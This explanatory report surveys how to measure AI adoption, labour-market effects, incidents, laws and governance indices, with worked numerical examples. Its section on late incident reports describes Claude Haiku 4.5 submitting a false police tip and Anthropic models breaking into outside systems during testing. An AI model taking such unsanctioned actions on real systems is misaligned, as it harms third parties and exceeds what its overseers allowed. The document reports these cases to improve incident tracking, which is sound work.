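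Comparison groups are the hardest part to arrange now that so many people refuse to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to avoid this problem in a pilot where everyone had AI, but some participants were randomly given Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

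METR set the task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the result covers only one task with an easily measured outcome, and it compares two models without showing how much either one helps. A monitoring team could repeat the task with each new model and multiply the speed-ups together to build a series. It would need new participants each time, because anyone who had done the task before would already know which changes worked.

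## Measuring who uses AI and what it does to work

In late 2026, three widely quoted figures gave very different impressions of how far AI had spread through business. About a quarter of US businesses were using it, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit.

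The three cannot all measure the same thing, because that would mean more companies profit from AI than use it. The level of *adoption*, the use of AI by people or organisations, depends on who counts as a user, how often they use AI and what they use it for.

| | Census Bureau | Gallup | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Businesses, each counting once | Employees | People answering for their organisation |
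| Question | Does the business use AI in any of its functions? | How often do you use AI in your job? | Has AI contributed to operating profit? |
| Period | Two weeks | Usual frequency, as of August 2026 | Survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 |
| Sample | US businesses of all sizes | US employees, from a randomly recruited panel | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue |
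| Depth of use | Any | From a few times a year to daily | Enough to affect profit |

McKinsey's 37% describes a result of using AI, and its figure for use itself is far higher. In its survey, 89% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, more than three times the Census figure. The sample includes many organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, but they explain only a small part of the difference. Even if all of them used AI, about 83% of the smaller organisations would also have to use it for the total to reach 89%. Many of those smaller organisations may still be far larger than a typical American business. People whose organisations use AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for neither problem.

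### Counting firms and counting employees

Company size matters even within one survey. In this illustration with invented numbers, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, as in the Census data.

| Size of firm | Firms | Employees per firm | Firms using AI | Employees of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 5 | 153 (17%) | 765 |
| Medium | 90 | 50 | 27 (30%) | 1,350 |
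| Large | 10 | 1,000 | 4 (40%) | 4,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 19 on average | 184 (18%) | 6,115 of 19,000 (32%) |

Both totals are correct, since 18% of firms use AI and 32% of employees work for a firm that does. The real figures at the turn of 2026 were almost the same. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. A ministry that advises small businesses needs the share of firms, while one that plans training for workers needs the employment-weighted share.

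Neither is the share of employees who use AI themselves. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 46% of employees told Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. Even if every employee of every AI-using firm used it, they would make up only 32% of employees. At least 14% of employees were therefore using AI in ways or places that the Census survey missed. Some work for governments, which a business survey leaves out. Others use AI too rarely to be counted in a two-week window, or use a chatbot without the knowledge of the person who fills in the firm's form.

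It is easy to confuse the share of employees with the share of organisations. Gallup reports that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but further down the same page it misstates this as 49% of US organisations. The share of organisations is about half that in the Census figures.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. At the start of 2026, more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, according to Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026). In the United States, only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Leaving out the smallest firms raises the French figure, but this can't explain the whole gap, because the American figure covers only large firms. Different questions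 and samples probably explain much of the rest, since medium-sized French firms seem unlikely to be so far ahead of large American ones.

### How a new question creates a jump

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Many firms that used it to write job adverts or do their accounts could reasonably answer no. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. This almost doubled the reported share of firms using AI, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

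By a rough calculation, around two-thirds of the apparent rise in firms' AI use in the second half of 2025 came from the new wording of the survey question. About 9% of firms used AI at the end of June, judging from a note by the Federal Reserve (2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share grew by 68% in the year to September, before the question changed. At that pace, the share would have risen from 9% in June to about 12% by the end of December, but the published figure was 18%.

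The new question better captures what most people mean by a business using AI, but switching to it broke the continuity of the Bureau's trend data. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change but also describes a Census economist who opposed it for that reason. Asking a random tenth of the sample the old question for another year would have let the Bureau link the two series.

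A change of definition can also make adoption appear to fall when it hasn't. McKinsey's adoption figure dropped from 58% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, when it switched from asking whether firms had embedded an AI capability in their processes or products to asking whether they had adopted AI in at least one function. Adding an answer option can also make results hard to compare over time. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added "don't know" to its question about whether the respondent's organisation had implemented AI, and it warns against comparing later results with earlier ones.

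Trends are clearer when the wording of a survey question stays the same. The Census share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, so the one-quarter share that Fortune reported in December 2026 suggests a real rise in the second half of the year. In Gallup's data, the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a year rose from 50% in February to 53% in August, while the share who use it daily rose from 13% to 16%. In relative terms, daily use grew by nearly a quarter and use at least a few times a year by only 6%. Gallup's February survey had 23,717 respondents, and a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain either rise.

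### What each source misses

*Official business surveys* are the only sources here designed to represent firms of every size, including those that don't use AI. Poleg's (2026) chart *AI adoption by firm size*, which uses only the current Census question, shows that about one-fifth of the smallest firms and over one-third of the largest used AI in August 2026. In these figures, a firm that uses a chatbot for emails counts the same as one that has automated its customer service.

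These surveys also ask about plans, which makes them a useful leading indicator. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it. Over a longer period, TechInformed reports, adoption first fell short of firms' expectations and then exceeded them. Plans to use AI have still been more accurate than forecasts of job cuts. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction, and 39% now expect one.

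*Worker surveys* show how often people use AI and in which industries. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in most other industries. The surveys provide much weaker evidence of how AI affects work. In organisations that have implemented AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. These answers are self-reports, and METR's trial of experienced developers showed that people can badly misjudge their own productivity gains.

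*Company usage logs* record what people do with a product. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET. It then has Claude classify the conversations as "automative", where AI does the task for the person, or "augmentative", where it helps the person do it. The index covers only Claude's users and doesn't show whether anyone used the answer. The March 2025 release included only the consumer app, and later releases added requests that other companies' software sends directly to the model.

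Logs often give shares of use, which can hide growth. In an invented example, programming falls from 40% to 30% of conversations while the total number of conversations triples, so there are 2.25 times as many programming conversations as before.

*Payment data*, such as records from Ramp, a business payments company, show when a firm starts paying for AI and don't depend on anyone's memory. They miss free tools, AI features inside software the firm already buys, and models it runs on its own computers. The records also cover only one payment company's customers, who may be quicker than other firms to try new software. Price cuts also hide some of the growth in use, as they did in Anthropic's revenue. If prices halve and use grows by 50%, spending falls by a quarter.

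A government could overcome some of these limits by combining records from several companies. Stein and colleagues note that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment providers, and suggest the same arrangement for data on AI use. They expect AI companies to worry that figures by industry would reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Aggregating the data would help address that concern and help protect the privacy of users who type personal details into a chatbot.

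### Exposure, and how researchers use it

AI use can be widespread without changing anyone's employment. To look for effects, researchers usually begin with *exposure*, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with.

The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering quality. In the version that most later studies use, a task counts fully if the model alone could do this, and counts half if the model would need extra software. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and four count half, has an exposure of 0.6.

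Exposure estimates don't predict job losses, because a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may lose work to AI or win more clients. The estimates also vary with the definition of exposure. A chart by DG Trésor, the French Treasury, collects estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI that range from 5% to 60%. A monitoring team should therefore use exposure to rank occupations rather than publish it as a count of jobs at risk.

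According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several prominent studies match exposure with employment records. The usual procedure is:

1. Rate the tasks and combine the ratings into a score for each occupation.
2. Rank the occupations and divide them into groups, often fifths.
3. Match the groups to payroll, tax or survey records.
4. Compare how employment or hiring has changed in each group since a starting date, usually November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
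5. Look for another difference that AI should produce and rival explanations should not, such as one between younger and older workers in the same occupations.

### The 19% gap among young Americans

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied this method to records from the payroll company ADP. It followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

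Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by 4%. Firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations, but the young workers already in them were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before.

The 19% gap can include young people who took other jobs instead of exposed ones, so it isn't the share that AI has put out of work. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and that ten who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead. Employment is then 90 in one group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18%, with nobody unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew.

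The headline figure is also calculated differently now. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, using a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison, which would have given 15% in July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by 4 points since then, rather than the 6 points implied by comparing the 13% and 19% headline figures.

Several things other than AI could have caused the gap. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dispute the AI explanation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the pair's work on interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. To test the interest-rate explanation and others, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between occupations. The intervals here are calculated from their standard errors.

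| Adjustment | Employment gap, ages 22 to 25 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. But the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

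Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so recent graduates may be less well prepared, which would reduce hiring in graduate jobs with or without AI. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the results with and without this adjustment as a range. They can't narrow this range much with the available data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

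The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but a return to normal can't explain the remaining 17 or so, which took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from the usage logs. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where people mainly use it to assist with their own work. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that difference. This isn't proof, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts rather than estimates of AI's effect.

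The size of the gap also may not apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services and disagreed most in education, health and public administration. ADP's sample has few very small firms, so young people may have found work with employers outside it.

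### France, Canada and the missing office jobs

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could most easily do or assist with the work. They also found that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

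Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Contract terminations fell too, so this figure is not the net loss of jobs. For example, suppose a firm with 1,000 employees used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100. If it now hires 80 and loses 80, hiring has fallen by a fifth and the firm stays the same size, though the young people it would have hired are still worse off.

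The French results also leave the role of remote work unclear. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) emphasises that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. But youth hiring would also fall in much the same occupations if firms have become reluctant to train beginners they rarely see in person.

Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in November, which MoneySense reported under the title *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to causes that affect the whole labour market. An earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), had found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December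 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette listed adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States as other possible influences on recent trends.

The Bank of Canada looked at a different outcome and found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations were having increasing difficulty finding work. Both findings can be true because people with jobs greatly outnumber those looking for one, so total employment can keep growing while a small group struggles to find work.

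Axios reported in November, in *1m+ missing jobs*, that the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US had found a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs in the United States. The headline estimate compares white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend, rather than comparing exposed and unexposed workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the trend implies that employers should have added 800,000 jobs. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

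An estimate of this kind is very sensitive to the assumed trend. Suppose there were 60 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020 and the trend was growth of 1% a year. Assuming 0.8% instead would lower the expected total for mid-2026 by about 800,000 jobs, which would eliminate more than half of a shortfall of 1.5 million. Employers in some industries also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, so part of the later decline may be a correction.

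### Why the studies differ

| Study | Comparison | What it makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Younger and older workers, in more and less exposed occupations | A shock that hits all ages in an occupation equally; a slump confined to technology firms | Worse schooling; jobs moving to firms outside the data |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Youth hiring by occupation; total employment by firms' use of AI | A fall in youth hiring that is the same everywhere | Remote work; other differences between firms that use AI and those that don't |
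| Statistics Canada, November | Youth hiring in more and less exposed jobs | AI as the main cause of the overall decline | An effect of AI too small or too recent to stand out |
| Burning Glass Institute | White-collar employment and its earlier trend | A wave of layoffs as the main cause | Interest rates, a correction after the pandemic, a badly chosen trend |

The studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. None found that AI caused a large fall in total employment. The American and French studies found weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations, and only the Canadian study found that hiring had weakened similarly in other occupations. Canada's economy has had its own problems, which could hide a modest effect of AI. The American and French studies may also attribute to AI exposure the effects of education or remote work.

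A general slowdown in hiring could also produce part of the pattern. When firms stop recruiting but keep their existing staff, people entering the labour market suffer most, whatever the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that the gap also appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, whose careers depend on new hiring in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

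Better evidence would come from comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP's records don't identify the firms. Statistical offices are better placed, since they often hold both survey answers about AI and payroll or tax records for the same businesses. Still, a growing firm may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire. Following each firm from several years before it adopted AI would show whether its hiring trend already differed from that of similar firms.

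## Following incidents, laws and public institutions

Much of society's response to AI consists of events and documents, such as accidents, lawsuits, statutes and school rules, rather than numerical data like payrolls and survey results. To track these over time, a monitoring team has to *code* them, which means sorting them into categories using written criteria.

1. *Define what counts.* For incidents, the team has to decide whether near misses count, how large a part AI must have played, and whether a scam with ten victims is one incident or ten.
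2. *Write a codebook.* It defines each category and gives one example that belongs and one that only seems to. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, also tie every score to the legal provision that supports it. They record which sources they searched, what evidence was missing and their cut-off date.
3. *Have two people code the same sample.* They work separately and don't discuss it until both have finished.
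4. *Measure their agreement.* If it is low, the team clarifies the rules and tests them on a new sample.
5. *Keep the rules fixed, or recode the past.* Otherwise a change in the rules will look like a change in the world, as it did when the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI use.

### How well coders agree

The percentage of matching codes can mislead when one category is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each mark 10 of 100 incidents as serious, but only four are the same ones. They agree on 88 incidents, the four serious ones and 84 others. That sounds good, but two people who each picked 10 incidents at random would agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

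kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Trained reviewers can disagree considerably about how to classify an AI incident. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same 10 incidents. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Ten incidents are too few for precise figures, but if different people code severity in different years, the change of coder could easily produce an apparent trend.

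MIT's tracker normally uses an AI model to classify incidents, and MIT tested eight models against the answers the human reviewers had agreed on. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight agreed with those answers less than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 did at least as well as the human baseline on all five classifications. This result probably overstates the model's performance, because MIT based the clarifications on the models' mistakes on the same 10 incidents. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

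AI coders greatly reduce the work in the fifth step. MIT intends to reclassify the whole database with the new model and instructions, which few teams would have the resources to do by hand. Otherwise, classifications from before and after the switch in models would not be comparable.

Researchers can also recode old evidence when their categories change, if they have kept the originals. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, did this for an index that scores countries on AI governance. The 2024 edition had a single topic for labour protection and the right to work, which the 2026 edition split into labour protections and retraining. The researchers assigned each item of 2024 evidence to one or both of the new topics. They compare the editions only on simple facts, such as whether a country has a policy on a topic and whether it is binding, and warn against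 comparing overall scores.

### Two incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both record harm from AI, but their totals differ by a factor of ten.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public reports that people submit or editors find | News articles that software collects |
| Who classifies | Human editors | AI |
| What counts | Harms and near harms from AI in real-world use | *Incidents*, where harm has happened, and *hazards*, where it plausibly could |
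| Total in mid-November 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1828 | About 18,935 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the OECD's wider definition. On 9 and 10 November, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, a forecast of job losses in Germany, and Norway's new limits on data centres. Norway's limits are a government's response to a risk, so anyone who used the hazard count to measure danger would record more danger whenever governments acted to reduce it.

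Automatic classification also makes odd mistakes. One entry described hackers in Hyderabad using AI agents to commit significant financial fraud, but the monitor classed it as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. A team using this source should read a sample of entries before relying on its split between incidents and hazards.

The OECD's total can also fall. It dropped from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 17,048 roughly two days later, possibly because duplicates were removed or entries reclassified. A team that subtracts one month's total from the next may be measuring such revisions rather than new incidents, so it should download the entries and count them by date.

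The AI Incident Database grows more slowly, but its growth has sped up, based on the range of incident numbers in each period.

| Period of entry | New incident numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The table shows how quickly editors added incidents, not how often they happened. Atherton (2026), who edits the roundups, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the May to July batch includes a group from Kosovo because fake videos around the country's election prompted a search back through the local press. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 incidents listed as political influence, so without that search the category would have been less than half the size. The same batch also includes a wrongful arrest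 from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023.

Atherton's search improved the database by adding real incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored. It also suggests that the database is missing many incidents elsewhere. Our World in Data notes that undercounting is especially likely in regions with less media coverage.

### What a rising count can mean

In January, Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the database had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. A rise like this can come from more use of AI, more harm for each user, or more complete reporting:

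recorded incidents = users × harmful events per user × share of events recorded

In this illustration with invented numbers, all three change at once.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Harmful events per million users | 20 | 15 |
| All harmful events | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 3% |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 450 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.4 | 0.45 |

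The recorded count more than doubles, while actual harm rises by half and AI becomes safer for each user. Dividing the recorded count by the number of users corrects for wider use but not for better reporting, so the last row wrongly shows risk per user rising.

The number of users is also a poor denominator for some harms, since the victim of a deepfake scam may never have used AI. Distance driven is better for robotaxis, and the number of tasks attempted may be better for AI agents. The OECD also compares incidents with all AI news, and notes that they have fallen as a share of it even as they seem to get more media attention. But that share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

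The share of events recorded is the hardest part to estimate. In some fields the law requires reports, as it does for many crashes involving automated vehicles in the United States. A team can check what share of those reported crashes also appear in the incident database, and whether that share changes. New reporting requirements can also cause a sudden increase in the count. According to the OECD's monitor, Australia is setting up an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reports, so Australian figures may rise sharply even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

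### The false police tip and other late reports

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model the task of making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

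Anyone counting July's incidents in August or September would have missed this one. Newspapers are unlikely to hear of such events unless the company or the recipient discloses them, and the recipient may not know. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers an earlier disclosure, on 30 July, that models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed. In August, Anthropic searched more widely and found another case, from January, that its first search had missed.

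The date on a database entry may not show when the incident happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the break-ins took place between April and July. A team should record separately when an incident happened, when someone discovered it, when it became public and when it entered the database.

With these dates, the team can estimate how many recent incidents have yet to be added to a database. Suppose that in past years a database held 40% of a quarter's incidents when the quarter ended and 90% a year later (invented figures). If it now holds 180 incidents from the third quarter of last year and 80 from the quarter that has just ended, the estimated total for each quarter is 200 (180 ÷ 0.9 and 80 ÷ 0.4). There is therefore no sign of a fall, even though the recorded count is less than half as large.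 The AI Incident Database has a page showing the delay between each incident and its first published report, which is a good place to start.

This correction assumes that delays follow their past pattern. Delays in company disclosures don't, because one internal search can reveal months of incidents at once. A jump in the count caused by such a search is evidence that the company looked harder, and the team should mark it on the chart. A company that never searches will have a cleaner record than Anthropic's, so it would place better in a ranking of developers by number of incidents.

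Incident reports can also show how institutions react. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined how different parts of society responded to all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. The database's maintainers had tried to collect official responses from developers and the organisations using their systems, but received very few. News reports of the incidents contained much more about what courts, regulators and others had done. A team studying public institutions may therefore find it useful to code the responses even when there is too little detail about an incident to explain what went wrong.

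### Counting laws

The Stanford AI Index counts AI laws by keyword. For its 2024 and 2025 editions, researchers searched the legislative records of more than a hundred countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted the enacted national laws that contained it. The Index also tracks laws in US states and mentions of AI in parliamentary debates.

Counting laws that contain a key phrase is cheap and repeatable. It is a good measure of how much attention legislators pay to AI, but a much worse measure of what they have done about it. A budget law with one paragraph on AI research counts as much as a comprehensive AI statute, and a law on "automated decision systems" isn't counted at all if it never uses the phrase. The country totals cover only national legislatures, so they leave out the EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries.

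That last omission is serious. A foreword to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI Act with about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the 2024 edition. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues reviewed AI policies in 135 countries and found that 164 of 215 recent AI policies and laws (76%) were not binding. Where a country had a policy on one of their topics, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases.

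Binding laws differ in how they are enforced and when they apply. Prabhakar and colleagues describe Japan's 2025 AI law as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for companies. They also report that the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. They note that a later regulation changed the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems. A chart that dates the whole Act to 2024 therefore includes protections before they applied.

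A team can better judge a law's real force by recording separate dates for its proposal, passage, start and repeal, whether it carries a penalty, and who enforces it. The team needs other evidence to measure enforcement, such as the regulator's staff and budget, the investigations it opens and the fines it collects. Few fines can mean that companies obey or that nobody checks, so the team should also look at inspections. The framework of Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately covers only what policies provide on paper, not enforcement or results.

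### Decisions by school districts and voters

National counts also miss local decisions, which may affect people sooner. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres on nearly every measure.

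| Field | Rule | Why these events need it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One decision by one body | The ballots are 41 decisions, though they fell on one day |
| Stage | Announced, in force or ended, each with its date | Announcing a ban doesn't show that schools apply it |
| Direction | Restricts or permits | "Yes" can mean either, depending on how a measure is worded |
| Coverage | Number and type of people affected | Los Angeles covers all students, New York City only younger ones |
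| Stated reason | Every reason the decision's supporters give | Opponents of data centres cite utility bills, water use and air pollution |

The last field keeps analysts from miscoding votes against a data centre as opposition to AI. Someone may vote against a data centre because of its water use and still be happy to use AI.

Neither set of events shows how common such decisions are. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and national media are most likely to report on the largest. Measures on data centres reach the ballot mainly where opponents have organised, so the results don't represent the whole country. To estimate the rate among school districts, a team could draw a random sample of 200 and record their rules every six months. Most would probably have nothing newsworthy to report, so a collection of press articles would miss them.

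### The Global Index on Responsible AI

Country indices combine many coded documents and statistics into one score. The Global Index on Responsible AI asks how far governments have built the rules, institutions and conditions to protect people's rights as AI spreads. Its 2026 edition has 38 indicators. Of these, 37 fall into five equally weighted dimensions, which cover the inclusion of disadvantaged groups, ethics and the environment, work and skills, safety and public trust, and governments' own use of AI. Each dimension has three pillars, AI policy, the engagement of civil society organisations, and enabling conditions such as the rule of law. The last indicator records government uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring, and works as a penalty:

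score = (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × conditions) × penalty factor

A country with no documented case keeps its full score. Otherwise, the score is multiplied by 0.96 for one case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. For example, a country that scores 50, 20 and 60 on the three pillars has 30 + 2 + 18 = 50 points after weighting, which falls to 48 with one case and 45 with four. The penalty applied to 35 countries. The average final score was about 35 out of 100.

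The coding is unusually careful. Researchers in each country collected evidence in the original languages and archived it. Coordinators and independent reviewers then checked the researchers' coding decisions, and a central team looked for inconsistencies between countries.

The scoring rules are less convincing. A country can earn up to 22 points for its policy on a topic. Where the rules distinguish between binding and non-binding versions of the same type of document, the difference is one point. An implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring together add at most one more, though government programmes can add six. A voluntary guideline that covers its topic fully and applies to everyone in all sectors gets 9 points, or 41 out of 100, even if nothing is done to implement it. The paper's main criticism is that too many policies are voluntary and go unimplemented, but its score reflects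 the first problem only weakly.

The penalty is also small enough that, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well. Each of the seven categories of misuse can count only once, however many people it affects. Because the researchers need public evidence, a government that silences journalists may avoid the penalty altogether.

The evidence stops at 30 September 2025, so a team can use the index as a baseline but not to follow events in 2026.

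### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

A country may have good AI policies and still cope badly when something goes wrong. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose three groups of indicators for how well a society would cope. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society more prone to harm. *Coping capacity* covers the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures that reduce the risk or its effects, including *transformative* ones that change how society works.

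The framework is applied to one risk at a time, because a country can be well prepared for one risk and badly prepared for another. Gandhi and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological risks, using Australia as their example. For cyberattacks, hospitals' reliance on old software could indicate vulnerability, and the number of trained incident responders could indicate coping capacity. Active cyber defence is one of the framework's own examples of transformative capacity.

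In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They defined 16 indicators, searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, and coded 142 relevant excerpts. The documents covered the indicators best where safety and product strategy coincide, as with security products and controls on what each agent may do. Coverage was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as compensating people its agents harm and publicly disclosing incidents.

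The result describes what Microsoft publishes, and the company may do more or less in practice. Simons and colleagues also leave testing the agreement between coders for future work. Because MIT's two reviewers disagreed so much, researchers should test that agreement before comparing companies.

### One score or several

Simons and colleagues give Microsoft a profile but no overall score, so they don't have to choose weights. Weights can determine who ranks first. The example below uses invented scores for two countries on three pillars.

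| | First | Second | Third | Equal weights | First counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Country B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 | 62.5 |

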